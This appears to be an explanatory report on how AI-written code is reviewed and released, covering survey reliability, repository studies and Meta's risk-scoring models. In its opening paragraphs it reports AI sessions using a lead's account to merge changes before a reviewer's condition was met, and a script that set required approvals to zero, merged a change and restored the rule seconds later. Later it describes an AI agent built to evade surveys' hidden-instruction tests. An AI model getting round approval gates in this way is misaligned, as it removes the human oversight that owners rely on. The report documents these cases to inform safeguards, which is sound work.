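An approval can also hide a reviewer's reservations. One of the engineers approved two AI-built changes on condition that somebody corrected a misleading figure. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both changes before anyone had corrected the figure.

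The AI sessions could change the approval rule because they used the lead's account, which had permission to do so. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the rule ten seconds later. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only people's approvals towards the required number.

### What reviewers say they understand

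LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe about how well they understand the AI-written code they review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports the results. The survey reached 377 people, of whom 325 completed it. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code-review tool, sponsored the survey.

| Answer | Share |
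|---|---|
| Developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging | 82% |
| Understand the intent of the code but not every detail | 58% |
| Mostly check that the code runs and passes tests | 11% |
| Very confident they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones | 26% |
| Organisation relies on AI agents to review code those agents wrote | 47% |
| Reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's wider effects | 18% |

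The second and third rows add up to 69%. If the same people answered both questions, at least 51% of respondents work where developers manually review most or all AI code but describe a review that doesn't go into detail.

Manji cites a report by Anthropic that its engineers review what a change is meant to do instead of reading every line. This can be reasonable if something else checks that the code does what was intended, such as a test that the AI agent didn't write.

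The 58% is also hard to interpret without a matching figure for human-written code, because reviewers often don't follow every detail of a colleague's work either. The 26% does compare the two, but it counts only the top answer, so the other 74% would include anyone who was fairly confident.

Since 82% of organisations review most or all AI code manually and 47% use agents to review it, at least 29% must do both. The 47% therefore doesn't mean that nearly half have replaced human reviewers. "Those agents" could mean the same model checking its own work or a separate agent set up to criticise it. A separate agent may still make the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code if both use the same model. For this reason, Kirill Skrygan, chief executive of the programming-tool company JetBrains, expects reviewing agents to run on different models.

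In *The end of manual code review?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Skrygan predicts that within two years hardly any engineering organisation will review code manually. People would instead write the rules that agents must follow, such as which parts of a program may store data. Skrygan concedes that maintaining those rules can't be automated. This approach has already run into a problem at JetBrains, where two employees gave an agent contradictory instructions and it couldn't continue until they settled the matter.

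Stokel-Walker also reports a separate survey of 500 engineering leaders by LeadDev and Harness, a software-delivery company, in which 57% still required human review of every line of AI-generated code. Harness' *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026) describes the same 57% as using "human-in-the-loop" review for every line, a looser phrase that could also mean a person only approves each change. In either case, the leaders were describing how their company's process is supposed to work. The other LeadDev survey suggests that reviewers can follow such a process without understanding everything they read.

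### Who respondents hold accountable

In the CodeRabbit-sponsored survey, 48% of respondents said the person who requested a change is accountable for it in production when one AI agent writes it, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Another 14% chose the person who approved the change. The remaining 38% must have given a different answer or none.

So few respondents chose the approver probably because the scenario doesn't require anybody to approve the change. Those who did may have been thinking of whoever approved the automated process. The "person who requested the change" is also ambiguous. It could be a developer who instructed the agent and knows the code well, or a marketing manager who asked for a new kind of discount and has never seen any code. Respondents who chose the same answer may therefore disagree about a real case.

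The answers are opinions about responsibility and don't show what companies have written into their rules. According to Kerner, only 14% of respondents said their organisation had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. Another 42% said their organisation applied its guidelines inconsistently, and 42% said it left the matter to each team.

### Checking before the commit

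Developers can check AI-written code before any reviewer sees it, normally before the commit, which records a change in the project's history. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), only 48% of developers said they always check their AI-assisted code before committing it. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 developers in October 2025, all of whom had used AI at work within the past year.

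Survey respondents rated their agreement with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it", rather than reporting how often they checked. Of these, 48% agreed completely, 27% agreed somewhat, and 14% disagreed. A developer who skips the check only for spelling corrections might well choose "somewhat agree", so the 48% probably understates how common checking is. However, "check" could mean anything from reading every line to running the program once. Code that its author didn't check may also get a proper review later.

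Of the same developers, 38% said reviewing AI-written code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's code, and 27% said it took less. Most (61%) agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, and 36% said they had become more rigorous about code quality in response to AI.

The amount of code makes careful checking harder still. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that teams using AI say the volume of generated changes slows their reviews and makes reliability difficult to assess. The article covers JetBrains' October 2026 report on automated building, testing and deployment, and doesn't say how many teams gave this answer. In the LeadDev survey, 45% of respondents called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Since their organisation adopted AI, 38% said reviews had become slower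 and 25% said they had become faster.

*What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites an analysis in which DX, a company that studies developer productivity, found that the median pull request had grown by 64%. It also cites earlier research in which developers wanted to spend about 7% of their time on code review. In a 40-hour week, that is less than three hours, enough to read about 1,400 lines at a fast 500 lines an hour.

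The workload can far exceed that. At Bashi AI, engineers approved a median of 6.5 changes each on days when they approved any, and Manji describes a fairly typical AI-assisted change as 922 lines long. Reading 6.5 changes of that size at the same speed would take about 12 hours. This is a rough estimate, since sizes vary and some lines need little attention. But the engineers also had their own code to write, so they could hardly have read everything they approved on such a day.

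### What repository records show

Repository records don't rely on reviewers' own accounts, but they miss any checking that leaves no trace. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that, of the 33,596 agent-written pull requests from popular projects in the AIDev dataset, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% were reviewed only by AI, and 15.9% had some human participation.

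These figures don't mean that people waved through 84% of the code. They include requests that the projects never merged, and Duma and colleagues counted a silent approval as no review. They also compared agent-written and human-written requests within the same projects:

| | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
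| Review only by AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Some human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Within the same projects, people took part in reviewing both kinds of request about equally often. So the overall figure for agents is probably low more because of which projects they work on than because of how people treat their code.

About 26% of the comments people wrote on agent-written requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% on human-written requests. Someone who gives such an instruction may have studied the code or may only have seen a failed test. Most of the remaining comments fell into a category that includes detailed criticism but also "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so its size is only an upper limit on how often people commented on the substance of the code.

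Some comments from a person's account aren't by a person at all. *Merged, Not Measured* examined five open-source projects, including one called crewAI. There, 220 of 283 agent-written requests carried an AI-generated review posted from a maintainer's account. In 162 of them it was the only comment from anyone other than the author. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) therefore looked at approvals as well as comments:

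| | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,059 | 953 |
| Approved by somebody other than the author | 35% | 53% |
| Merged if approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged if not approved | 12% | 61% |

By these figures, about 19% of the merged agent-written requests had no third-party approval, compared with about 36% of the merged human-written ones. When a human-written request had no such approval, its author usually merged it, but agents were seldom allowed to merge their own unapproved work. So these projects were stricter with agents than with their own members, at least in formal approval. Nearly all the agent-written requests came from one agent, Devin, so the results may differ for other agents.

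In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed a different set of GitHub projects over time and counted only merged pull requests. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged requests from agents had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to nearly the rate for human-written requests, which stayed at about 14%. That 14% is much lower than the rates Duma and colleagues found, perhaps because projects review the requests they merge more carefully or because the two research teams defined review differently.

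Agent-written code gets either more or less independent review than human-written code, depending on whether the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer or as the code's author. That developer was the only person who examined the code in 40.1% of agent-written requests. The comparable figure for human-written requests was 21.5%. The developer knows what they asked for and may notice when the agent has misunderstood. But if they overlooked something in their instructions, such as how two discounts should combine, they may overlook it in the code too.

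Agarwal and colleagues contrast the fall in unreviewed code with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they gained experience with agents. Both trends could be real if more projects started to require a human review while individual reviewers became less attentive.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review when the code was AI-generated. Reviewers may have been stricter, or the code may have needed more correction.

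### How an AI review changes a human one

Many people now read a code change only after an AI has reviewed it. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated judgement instead of looking for evidence. A reviewer may accept a wrong finding from the AI, or miss a fault because the AI didn't mention it.

In a controlled study cited in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), experienced developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. The AI's comments redirected their attention, and they found a larger number of minor problems but no additional serious ones. They saved no time and felt no more confident. Attention given to a confusing variable name, for example, wasn't available for checking a price calculation, though the study doesn't show that AI reviews made people worse at finding serious faults.

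In the LeadDev survey, 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. These checks catch false alarms but do little about faults the tool missed, because there is no comment to verify. Manji makes the same point about reviewers who check an agent's findings and may share its blind spots.

Participants in Singh and colleagues' experiment were more likely to accept wrong revisions when they had trouble understanding complicated code. Some of what looks like automation bias in code review may be this ordinary difficulty.

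### Reviewers who keep close control

Reviewers can keep control without reading every change equally closely, provided they know which changes need the most attention. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, says most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for a review, a person checks that engineer's work until their record improves. Gill would always send changes to payments or access rights to an engineer responsible for that area. This arrangement depends on recognising risky changes, but 68% of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny.

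The two engineers who worked with Manji rated how far they agreed that they had read and understood every line of AI-built changes. One chose 3 out of 5 and the other chose 4. The first wrote, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." This engineer let AI agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review, but kept control by checking the agents' findings against real data and deciding whether to block the change. The second looked at the tests the agent had written and watched for needlessly complicated code.

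Both engineers said that their reviews had made a difference when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or extreme values, and that simply reading the code had added little. Two engineers can't represent the profession, and these two were answering questions from their technical lead, so they had a reason to present themselves as careful. But GitHub's records support one of their examples. The first engineer ran a test from an AI-built change five times, and it failed three times, although the automated checks had passed. The author fixed it before the merge.

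## How sampling and sponsorship affect the survey figures

Unlike the two engineers at Bashi AI, respondents to a large commercial survey don't have to answer to their own technical lead. But the results still depend on how the survey firm found them, whether they answered honestly, and what the sponsor chose to ask and publish.

### From respondents to organisations

Tricentis' 60% is a share of respondents, not organisations, so a bank that employed three of the 2,501 would have counted three times, possibly with different answers. The country samples were also not proportional to population. Frontier Enterprise's *3 in 5 Singapore firms now ship untested code* reports 500 respondents from Singapore, while Zahorsky's *Poor Software Quality Costs Companies Millions* reports 250 from Germany, which has about 14 times the population. If Germany had supplied 500 and Singapore 250, the 60% would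 have risen by less than a point, but the change could matter more for a question on which countries differ widely.

A sample generalises best when it is drawn at random from a complete list. Pew Research Center, a US research institute, surveys the American public this way, selecting home addresses at random and sending invitations by post. Opt-in panels are cheaper and consist of people who signed up to answer surveys, often after seeing an online advert and usually for a small reward. Pew Research Center (2023) compared both kinds of sample with government statistics on 28 subjects, and the average error of the opt-in samples was twice as large.

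Tricentis doesn't say how Censuswide recruited its respondents. The most likely source is an opt-in panel, since few other methods reach so many people in six countries within a month. Asking a panel provider for details doesn't always help. One told the pollster Gary Langer that it recruited "by invitation", which turned out to mean a banner advert on social media (Langer, *Opt-in Online Research*, 2026). Some panels also use routers, which ask a few screening questions and send each person to one of several waiting surveys. If a router sent all AI tool users to a survey about AI, a survey about testing might reach mostly people who didn't use those tools.

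### Why a margin of error can mislead

For a random sample, the usual formula for a survey's margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the result and n is the number of respondents. The result plus or minus this margin gives a range that would contain the true figure in about 95 of 100 such samples. For Tricentis' 60%, the formula gives a margin of about two percentage points.

The same method gives a margin of error of about 2.6 points for the difference between the two years' results on untested code. By that measure, the fall from 63% to 60% would look like a small but real improvement. But the formula covers only random sampling error. It doesn't account for the four countries that Tricentis dropped or the kind of person who joins a panel. If the panel is unrepresentative, a larger sample will narrow the margin of error without correcting the bias.

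The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US pollsters, used to oppose margins of error for opt-in samples altogether, and one of its task forces called them misleading in 2010. Since 2015 it has accepted a measure of precision if the pollster explains the model and assumptions behind it. In its guidance on the new rule, AAPOR (2016) suggests wording that pollsters can use to state the main assumption, which is that after weighting, the sample doesn't differ from the population in ways that affect the result, and to state whether anybody checked it. Weighting means counting some respondents more than others, for instance because the sample has too few women.

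AAPOR warns that the simple formula understates the margin of error even for most random samples. A common correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. For 1,000 respondents and a result of 50%, the simple margin is 3.1 points, and the corrected margin is 4.4 points if c is 1. The correction accounts for uneven weights but still assumes that the weighted sample is unbiased.

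Pollsters may also decline to give a margin of error. Tricentis' 2026 report doesn't print one, which is better than printing one that readers would misunderstand. VentureBeat's monthly surveys call for the same caution, because calling a change statistically significant, as Plumb does, treats each month's volunteers as a random sample. The margin-of-error formula is still useful as a minimum test, because a difference too small to stand out even in a random sample needs no further explanation.

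### Large swings between Tricentis' two surveys

The results for individual countries changed far more than the total. The 2025 figures in this table come from ITPro, Frontier Enterprise and Gerstl, in *Software Quality Takes a Backseat*. The US figure for that year is approximate, because ITPro gives only the difference between the US and British figures.

| Share shipping untested or not fully tested code | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points |
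|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 73% | 49% | −24 |
| Germany | 74% | 68% | −6 |
| US | about 61% | 60% | −1 |
| Singapore | 47% | 60% | +13 |
| All countries surveyed | 63% | 60% | −3 |

Frontier Enterprise attributes the rise in Singapore to pressure from leaders for speed, but the British figure fell over the same 13 months, which would mean that leaders there had become much more patient. The change in the question's wording is not a good explanation either, because it would probably have pushed every country's figure in the same direction. It seems more likely that Censuswide reached different kinds of people in the two years.

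The figures for financial losses are even less stable. In 2025, Tricentis reported that 42% of organisations believed poor software quality cost them $1 million or more a year. In 2026, it reported that 20% were losing more than $1 million. If both figures are accurate, about half the affected organisations cut their losses below $1 million within a year, while shipping untested code almost as often as before. Tricentis sells testing tools and would have reason to publicise such an improvement, but neither the 2026 report nor its press release mentions the earlier figure.

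One of several more ordinary explanations is that few companies keep an account for the cost of poor software, so respondents have to estimate the combined cost of repairs, outages and lost customers. Two people at the same company could easily give answers that differ by a factor of five.

The 20% may also leave out some respondents who lost more than $1 million. The 2026 report describes the same group as losing "up to $5 million", so their survey answer probably covered losses between $1 million and $5 million. Another 45% put their losses between $500,000 and $1 million. The report doesn't account for the remaining 35%, some of whom may have lost more than $5 million. The comparable figure for 2026 could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 55%, and there may have been no fall.

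Company size could also have affected the 2025 figure. In 2026, 40% of enterprises with more than 1,000 employees reported losses between $1 million and $5 million, twice the share in the whole sample. If most respondents in 2025 worked for companies of that size, the 42% would be unsurprising, but the 2025 press release doesn't give company sizes.

The change in the countries surveyed can't fully explain the drop, because the figure also fell within Germany. Gerstl reports that 41% of German companies lost at least $1 million in 2025. For 2026, Zahorsky reports that nearly one in three lost more than $1 million.

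Tricentis' *Quality gaps cost organizations millions, report finds* (2025) gives the 2025 figure as 40%, while the press release from the same day gives 42%. This small difference is a reason not to read much into changes of two or three points in these surveys.

The mix of jobs also changed. The 2026 method note no longer lists software developers, and it adds investors. An investor may know what a company's outages cost but is unlikely to know whether its developers skipped a test. But the main text of the 2026 press release mentions developers and chief executives, so it is unclear exactly who took part. Tricentis hasn't said how many respondents were in each group.

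### What a sponsor can influence

Among its findings, the 2026 report advertises Tricentis' products, including an AI agent that assesses whether software is ready for release. A sponsor can usually influence a survey's questions, the answer options, and which results are published and compared. Tricentis' commercial interest doesn't mean that the company invented or altered any answers.

In 2025, Tricentis reported that 99.89% of 2,750 respondents thought autonomous testing would be useful in quality assurance, which means only about three people disagreed. This result looks like a product of how the question was asked. Opinion is seldom so uniform, and even a few careless answers would have produced more disagreement. If just 2% of respondents had picked "useful" or "not useful" at random, about 27 people would have chosen "not useful". Respondents probably saw a list of possible benefits,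 and anyone who ticked one counted as finding autonomous testing useful. The press release supports this reading because it also gives the shares who expected the most impact on speed (28%), quality (28%) and the analysis of test results (25%). Those answers are weak evidence of whether people wanted autonomous testing at all.

A company can also exaggerate an accurate result by comparing the wrong figures. Welsh compares the 93% of top executives who were confident in their testing strategy with the 30% of QA and DevOps leaders who were not. The comparable figure for QA and DevOps leaders is 70%, so the gap is 23 points, but a reader who misses the change in wording sees a gap of 63. Tricentis repeats the 93% and 30% figures on the report's download page.

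A survey's sponsor doesn't always benefit from one particular answer. In 2025, Tricentis presented high confidence in AI's release decisions as a sign that companies were ready for AI. When confidence fell in 2026, Welsh presented the fall as a reason to build approvals and oversight into AI tools, and named a Tricentis product designed to do so. Since the company could use either result in its marketing, the decline is somewhat more credible than a finding that could only help sales.

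### People who answer falsely

Some members of opt-in panels answer without reading, or lie about themselves to qualify for a reward. In February 2022, Pew Research Center asked members of such a panel whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said yes. Pew's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* also describes an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question in January 2024, 3% agreed.

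A larger test suggests that the problem isn't confined to the young. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) analysed answers that 11,114 US adults gave in November 2024. Four trap questions were about things that practically nobody has done, and 18% of respondents claimed to have done at least one. One in ten said they had visited the International Space Station. Separately, 7% answered yes to at least ten of 15 ordinary questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics.

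Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut that share from 7% to 1%. When Mercer instead kept only people whose names and addresses matched voter records, the share rose to 12%, because many honest people had refused to give their details and some dishonest ones had given details that matched. Requiring a work email address in a survey of executives might exclude honest respondents in the same way.

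These studies covered the general public, and none of them tested Censuswide. But surveys about software releases have a particular weakness because they look for people with uncommon jobs. Suppose a panel has 10,000 members, including 50 chief technology officers. If 1% of the others claim that job to get into a well-paid survey, about 100 impostors join the 50 real officers and supply two thirds of the answers. A panel can avoid this by verifying jobs beforehand, but Tricentis doesn't say whether Censuswide did.

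Sponsors may be unable to check for themselves whether survey respondents are genuine. Langer describes a British survey that appeared to show a religious revival among young adults. The polling firm YouGov later admitted that it had not activated some of its quality controls, and that fraudulent respondents had shifted the main result by a few points. Its client, the Bible Society, had no access to those controls and had relied on YouGov's assurances. Langer also cites a US criminal case in which prosecutors say a research firm's leaders spent ten years paying people to pose as genuine respondents.

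### AI agents that answer surveys

AI agents can now fill in surveys too. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built one in 2025 and concluded that researchers could no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human, according to the abstract in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). His experiment did not measure how many agents were already filling in surveys.

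In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often AI agents answer surveys on seven platforms. Their tests included hidden instructions that only software would read and checks for unnatural typing. Among 211 people the researchers supervised in person, 2.4% failed at least one test. The failure rate was 6% on the best platform, Prolific, and 41% on the worst, a version of Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The other five ranged from about 9% to 20%. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting in text, and each platform supplied only 76 to 205 respondents.

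A study funded by Prolific looked for AI chatbots in online survey data. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Most of the flagged answers were so poor that the researchers attributed them to old-fashioned scripts instead of chatbots. The study used Prolific's own detection tool, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't examine it. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that Westwood has not released the agent's code. They also argue that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining a believable account on a panel for months. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

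Cost gives surveys some protection against AI-written answers for now. Zhang and colleagues had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their tests. It escaped detection every time, but each survey took it 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23, while human participants earned $1. A survey that paid executives $20 would make the same agent profitable. Tricentis' 2026 survey may have contained more AI-written answers than the 2025 one because capable agents had become more common.

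### How much false answers change a result

False respondents tend to choose positive answers, as Courtney Kennedy explains in Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* This distorts a result more when the true share is small. If 5% of respondents always say yes and the true share is 2%, the survey result will be 0.95 × 2% + 5%, or about 7%. A true share of 60% would give a result of 62%. The last column of the table shows a pessimistic case in which 18% of respondents always say yes, the same share that failed Mercer's trap questions.

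| True share | Result if 5% always say yes | Result if 18% always say yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 20% |
| 34% | 37% | 46% |
| 60% | 62% | 67% |
| 83% | 84% | 86% |

So false answers are unlikely to explain why majorities reported shipping untested code or trusting AI to decide releases, but they could account for most of a small percentage. In the Harvard Business Review survey, 6% said their company fully trusted AI agents to run core processes. If 5% of that sample had always picked the most positive answer, the true figure would be about 1%.

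By the same arithmetic, people who choose the top answer regardless of the question could explain the whole fall in high confidence from 48% to 34% only if they made up about 21% of respondents in 2025 and none in 2026. That is unlikely, but a smaller difference between the two years could explain part of the fall. People who click at random instead pull the result of a yes-or-no question towards 50%.

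### Why the surveys are still worth using

Opt-in polls can give results close to those of random samples on broad questions, such as whether adults approve of the president. Kennedy says their errors are mainly about young adults and rare behaviour. A survey of randomly sampled software professionals would be better, but nobody has published one on release decisions. Company records can't show what people believe.

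A panel that always overstates trust by five points can still measure a fall correctly if the question is repeated, because the constant error cancels out. This works only if the wording, the recruitment and the mix of respondents stay the same, which they did not in Tricentis' surveys. Publishing individual answers can partly make up for such changes. Stack Overflow, whose respondents also volunteer, does this with names removed. When its 2026 survey stopped asking whether respondents were professional developers, Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) used the published answers to select people who write code as a main part of their job instead.

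Gaps between roles in the same survey are also fairly robust, since both groups answered the same question at the same time. Impostors who posed as executives and agreed with everything could inflate these gaps. In one case, 81% of chief executives had high trust in AI-driven tools, compared with 56% of QA and DevOps staff. For impostors to explain that whole gap, they would have to make up 57% of the supposed chief executives, assuming that all the QA and DevOps answers were genuine.

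Agreement between sponsors is most informative when their interests differ. Google sells AI tools, yet its DORA study for 2025 linked AI to new fragility in software delivery as well as to higher productivity, according to Splunk's *State of DevOps 2025*. That supports Tricentis' general claim that checking has not kept up with AI, but not its 60% figure. OutSystems' *Agentic AI Goes Mainstream in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that 94% of organisations are concerned about sprawl, a problem that Tricentis' respondents also named. This agreement is less informative because both companies sell platforms that they say will bring AI under control. OutSystems also reports that 96% already use AI agents "in some capacity", which could include a single trial.

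### Questions to ask about a survey figure

An AAPOR task force published 17 questions for users of survey data in 2016, as AAPOR's *Data Quality Metrics for Online Samples* recalls. For figures about AI and software releases, these matter most:

- Who paid for the survey, and could they have used the opposite result just as well?
- How did the survey firm find its respondents, and did it verify their jobs?
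- What was the exact question, and which answers count towards the figure?
- Does the percentage cover everybody who took part or a smaller group, and how many people is that?
- Could the respondents have known the answer, or were they guessing?
- If the figure has changed since last year, did the wording, the countries and the mix of jobs stay the same?
- Would the conclusion hold if one respondent in 20 had agreed with everything?
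- Has anybody with a different interest, or with records instead of opinions, found something similar?

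## How accurate AI is at judging whether software is ready

Surveys can show only how many people trust AI to decide releases. Checking whether that trust is justified requires comparing the AI's judgments with how the changes performed afterwards, and few companies have published such a comparison.

### Predicting harm in production

An AI that judges whether a change is ready has to predict whether the change will cause harm in production, which is a different task from finding bugs. Suppose a change at the online shop miscalculates prices in Swedish kronor, but the shop no longer sells to Sweden. A good bug finder would report the mistake, although releasing it would hurt nobody. Another change might contain no obvious mistake and still bring the site down, because it sends an extra query to a database already overloaded on the day of a sale.

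Passing tests is weak evidence that a change will behave well under real traffic, and no evidence that the test's author expected the right price.

### Missed faults, false alarms and base rates

A release gate can err by passing a change that causes harm (a missed fault) or by stopping one that would have been fine (a false alarm). The expected number of each depends on the base rate, the share of all changes that are bad.

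Suppose the shop's developers submit 1,000 changes, of which 50 would cause harm. That is a base rate of 5%, about the same as Prime Video reports. An AI gate sorts them like this:

| | Stopped | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad changes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good changes | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All changes | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The gate catches 80% of the bad changes, which researchers call its recall. Only 40 of the 135 changes it stops are bad, so its precision is about 30%, and developers will find that most of its stops were wrong. For automatic release, the most important figure is the share of passed changes that are bad, which here is 10 out of 865, or 1.2%.

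Overall accuracy is a poor guide. The gate classifies 895 of the 1,000 changes correctly, or 89.5%, but a gate that passed every change would be correct for 95% of them.

The results also change with the base rate of bad changes. If only five changes in 1,000 were bad, a gate with the same recall and false-alarm rate would stop four bad changes and about 100 good ones. Its precision would fall to 4%, but only about 0.1% of the changes it passed would be bad. That share would rise to 5.3% if 200 changes in 1,000 were bad. A supplier's figures from one customer may therefore be of little use to another.

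### When automatic release is worth the risk

Holding a change for a person to check costs time and delays the improvement. Say this costs the shop $500 per change, and that the person always finds the fault if there is one. Automatic release is then cheaper as long as the chance of a failure is below a break-even rate:

break-even rate = cost of holding a change ÷ cost of a failure

If a failure costs $20,000, the break-even rate is 2.5%. The changes that pass the gate fail 1.2% of the time, an average loss of about $230 per change, so the shop saves money by releasing them automatically. If a failure costs $100,000, the break-even rate is 0.5%. The average loss rises to almost $1,160 per change, so the shop should pay the $500.

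People also miss faults, which makes holding a change less valuable. If the shop's reviewers would catch only 40% of the bad changes that got past the gate, holding a change would save about $460 on average, slightly less than the $500 it costs, even when a failure costs $100,000. So a company needs to know how well both its reviewers and its AI perform.

It also needs a lot of data. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of passed changes are bad, the shop would have to release about 600 of them in a row without a failure.

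### How Meta scores the risk of a change

Meta has published more than most companies about predicting harm. Like Prime Video, it used to freeze changes during sensitive periods such as Black Friday. At first, its release engineers decided what to freeze. Later, experts listed the risky parts of the code and blocked every change to them, including changes that only added a comment.

Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, describe what replaced those lists. Meta gives each change a score for how likely it is to cause a serious incident, such as the loss of a core function or a major problem with privacy, pricing or billing. The model in use at the time was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts and turns the total into a probability. Its inputs included:

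- the size of the change and the number of files it touched
- how many people had edited those files before
- whether the same file or folder had been linked to an earlier incident
- how critical the affected service was
- the complexity and programming language of the code
- the author's experience

Abreu and colleagues compared the formula, which did not use the code itself, with several language models. The generative models used the title of the change, its author's test plan and the changed lines. Meta had trained the best of them, iDiffLlama-13B, on its own code and past changes. The researchers then trained it on changes labelled 1 if they had caused an incident and 0 if not, and used the probability it assigned to "1" as the risk score.

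Only 1,981 of the 855,282 changes in the training data had caused an incident, so the researchers resampled the data to have five harmless changes for every harmful one. They did not resample the test data, which had 181,052 changes from July to early October 2023 and 305 incidents, a base rate of 0.17%.

Meta used three levels of gating, stopping the riskiest 5% of changes at weekends, 10% when a fault would have a medium impact on users, and 50% at the most sensitive times. The table gives the share of incidents each model would have caught. The first row shows the expected result of stopping changes at random.

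| Model | Riskiest 5% stopped | Riskiest 10% stopped | Riskiest 50% stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| StarBERT, a smaller language model | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, trained on incidents | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, trained on incidents | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

Training on incidents accounted for most of the difference. When the researchers attached a separate classifier to iDiffLlama without retraining the model, it caught only 22.6% of incidents at the 10% level, fewer than the formula caught. These models were small by today's standards, but the result is a reason not to assume that an AI that writes good code can also predict which changes will fail.

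The best model did nearly as well in another part of Meta, where it caught 39.4% of 160 incidents at the 10% level.

These are good results for such a rare event, but most of the stopped changes were harmless. At the 10% level, iDiffLlama would have stopped about 18,100 changes to catch 129 incidents, or one for every 140 changes. It would have missed 176 incidents among the roughly 163,000 changes it let through, or about one in 930. If stopping a change cost Meta $500 and always prevented the incident, stopping the riskiest 10% would save money once an average incident cost more than about $70,000. Stopping the rest would save money only if an average incident cost more than about $460,000.

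Developers could not merge a change whose risk score exceeded the limit. They saw the score and the reasons for it, and could revise the change to lower its risk, wait until the freeze ended, or ask managers for an exception. A faulty change that a developer holds on Friday and merges on Monday may still cause an incident, though more engineers will be at work to deal with it. The capture rates therefore measure how many incident-causing changes Meta could have delayed or examined more closely, and the number of incidents it would have prevented is probably lower.

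The study's labels are a strength because experts at Meta trace each incident to its cause. Most researchers in this field instead infer which change caused a problem from the change that later fixed it.

### Later results from Meta and Prime Video

By August 2025 the score ran on a fine-tuned version of Llama, Meta's language model, and the company had found 19 uses for it. Meta (2025) reports that during a partner event in 2024, developers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with "minimal production impact", but it doesn't give the number of incidents. At the 2023 base rate, 10,000 random changes would have caused about 17 incidents, and 10,000 from the half that iDiffLlama rated safer would have caused about four. A company of Meta's size could describe either number as minimal.

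According to the same account, changes to configuration (the settings that control how software behaves) are another large source of incidents. Meta has started building separate models for them. A gate that examines only program code would miss these changes, and would probably have missed CrowdStrike's faulty detection rules too.

RADAR, which merges some of Meta's changes without a human reviewer, uses the risk score together with an AI code reviewer. The changes it merges cause incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, partly because it selects safe ones. In the 2023 test, changes in the half that iDiffLlama rated safer were about an eighth as likely to cause an incident as those in the riskier half, which gives a rough idea of how much selection contributes.

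The AI reviewer may account for some of the large remaining difference, but RADAR also has strict entry requirements. Adams and colleagues say that a prewritten prompt that generates changes must go 60 days without causing an incident before its output can skip human review. For changes that people write, only the safest 5% qualify by default. The risk score may also have improved. Adams and colleagues don't report how often the AI reviewer alone was right, which they could have tested by having people review a random sample of changes without seeing its verdict.

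The incident rate also covers every change that RADAR reviewed, although RADAR merged only about 62% of them. If developers abandoned some of the others, those changes could not have caused an incident and would make the rate look lower.

The paper includes one comparison with human reviewers, in a footnote. Experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If so, holding those changes for ordinary review would have delayed them without preventing any incidents. But the experts knew about the incidents, worked for the company that built the system, and had to guess what a colleague would have noticed.

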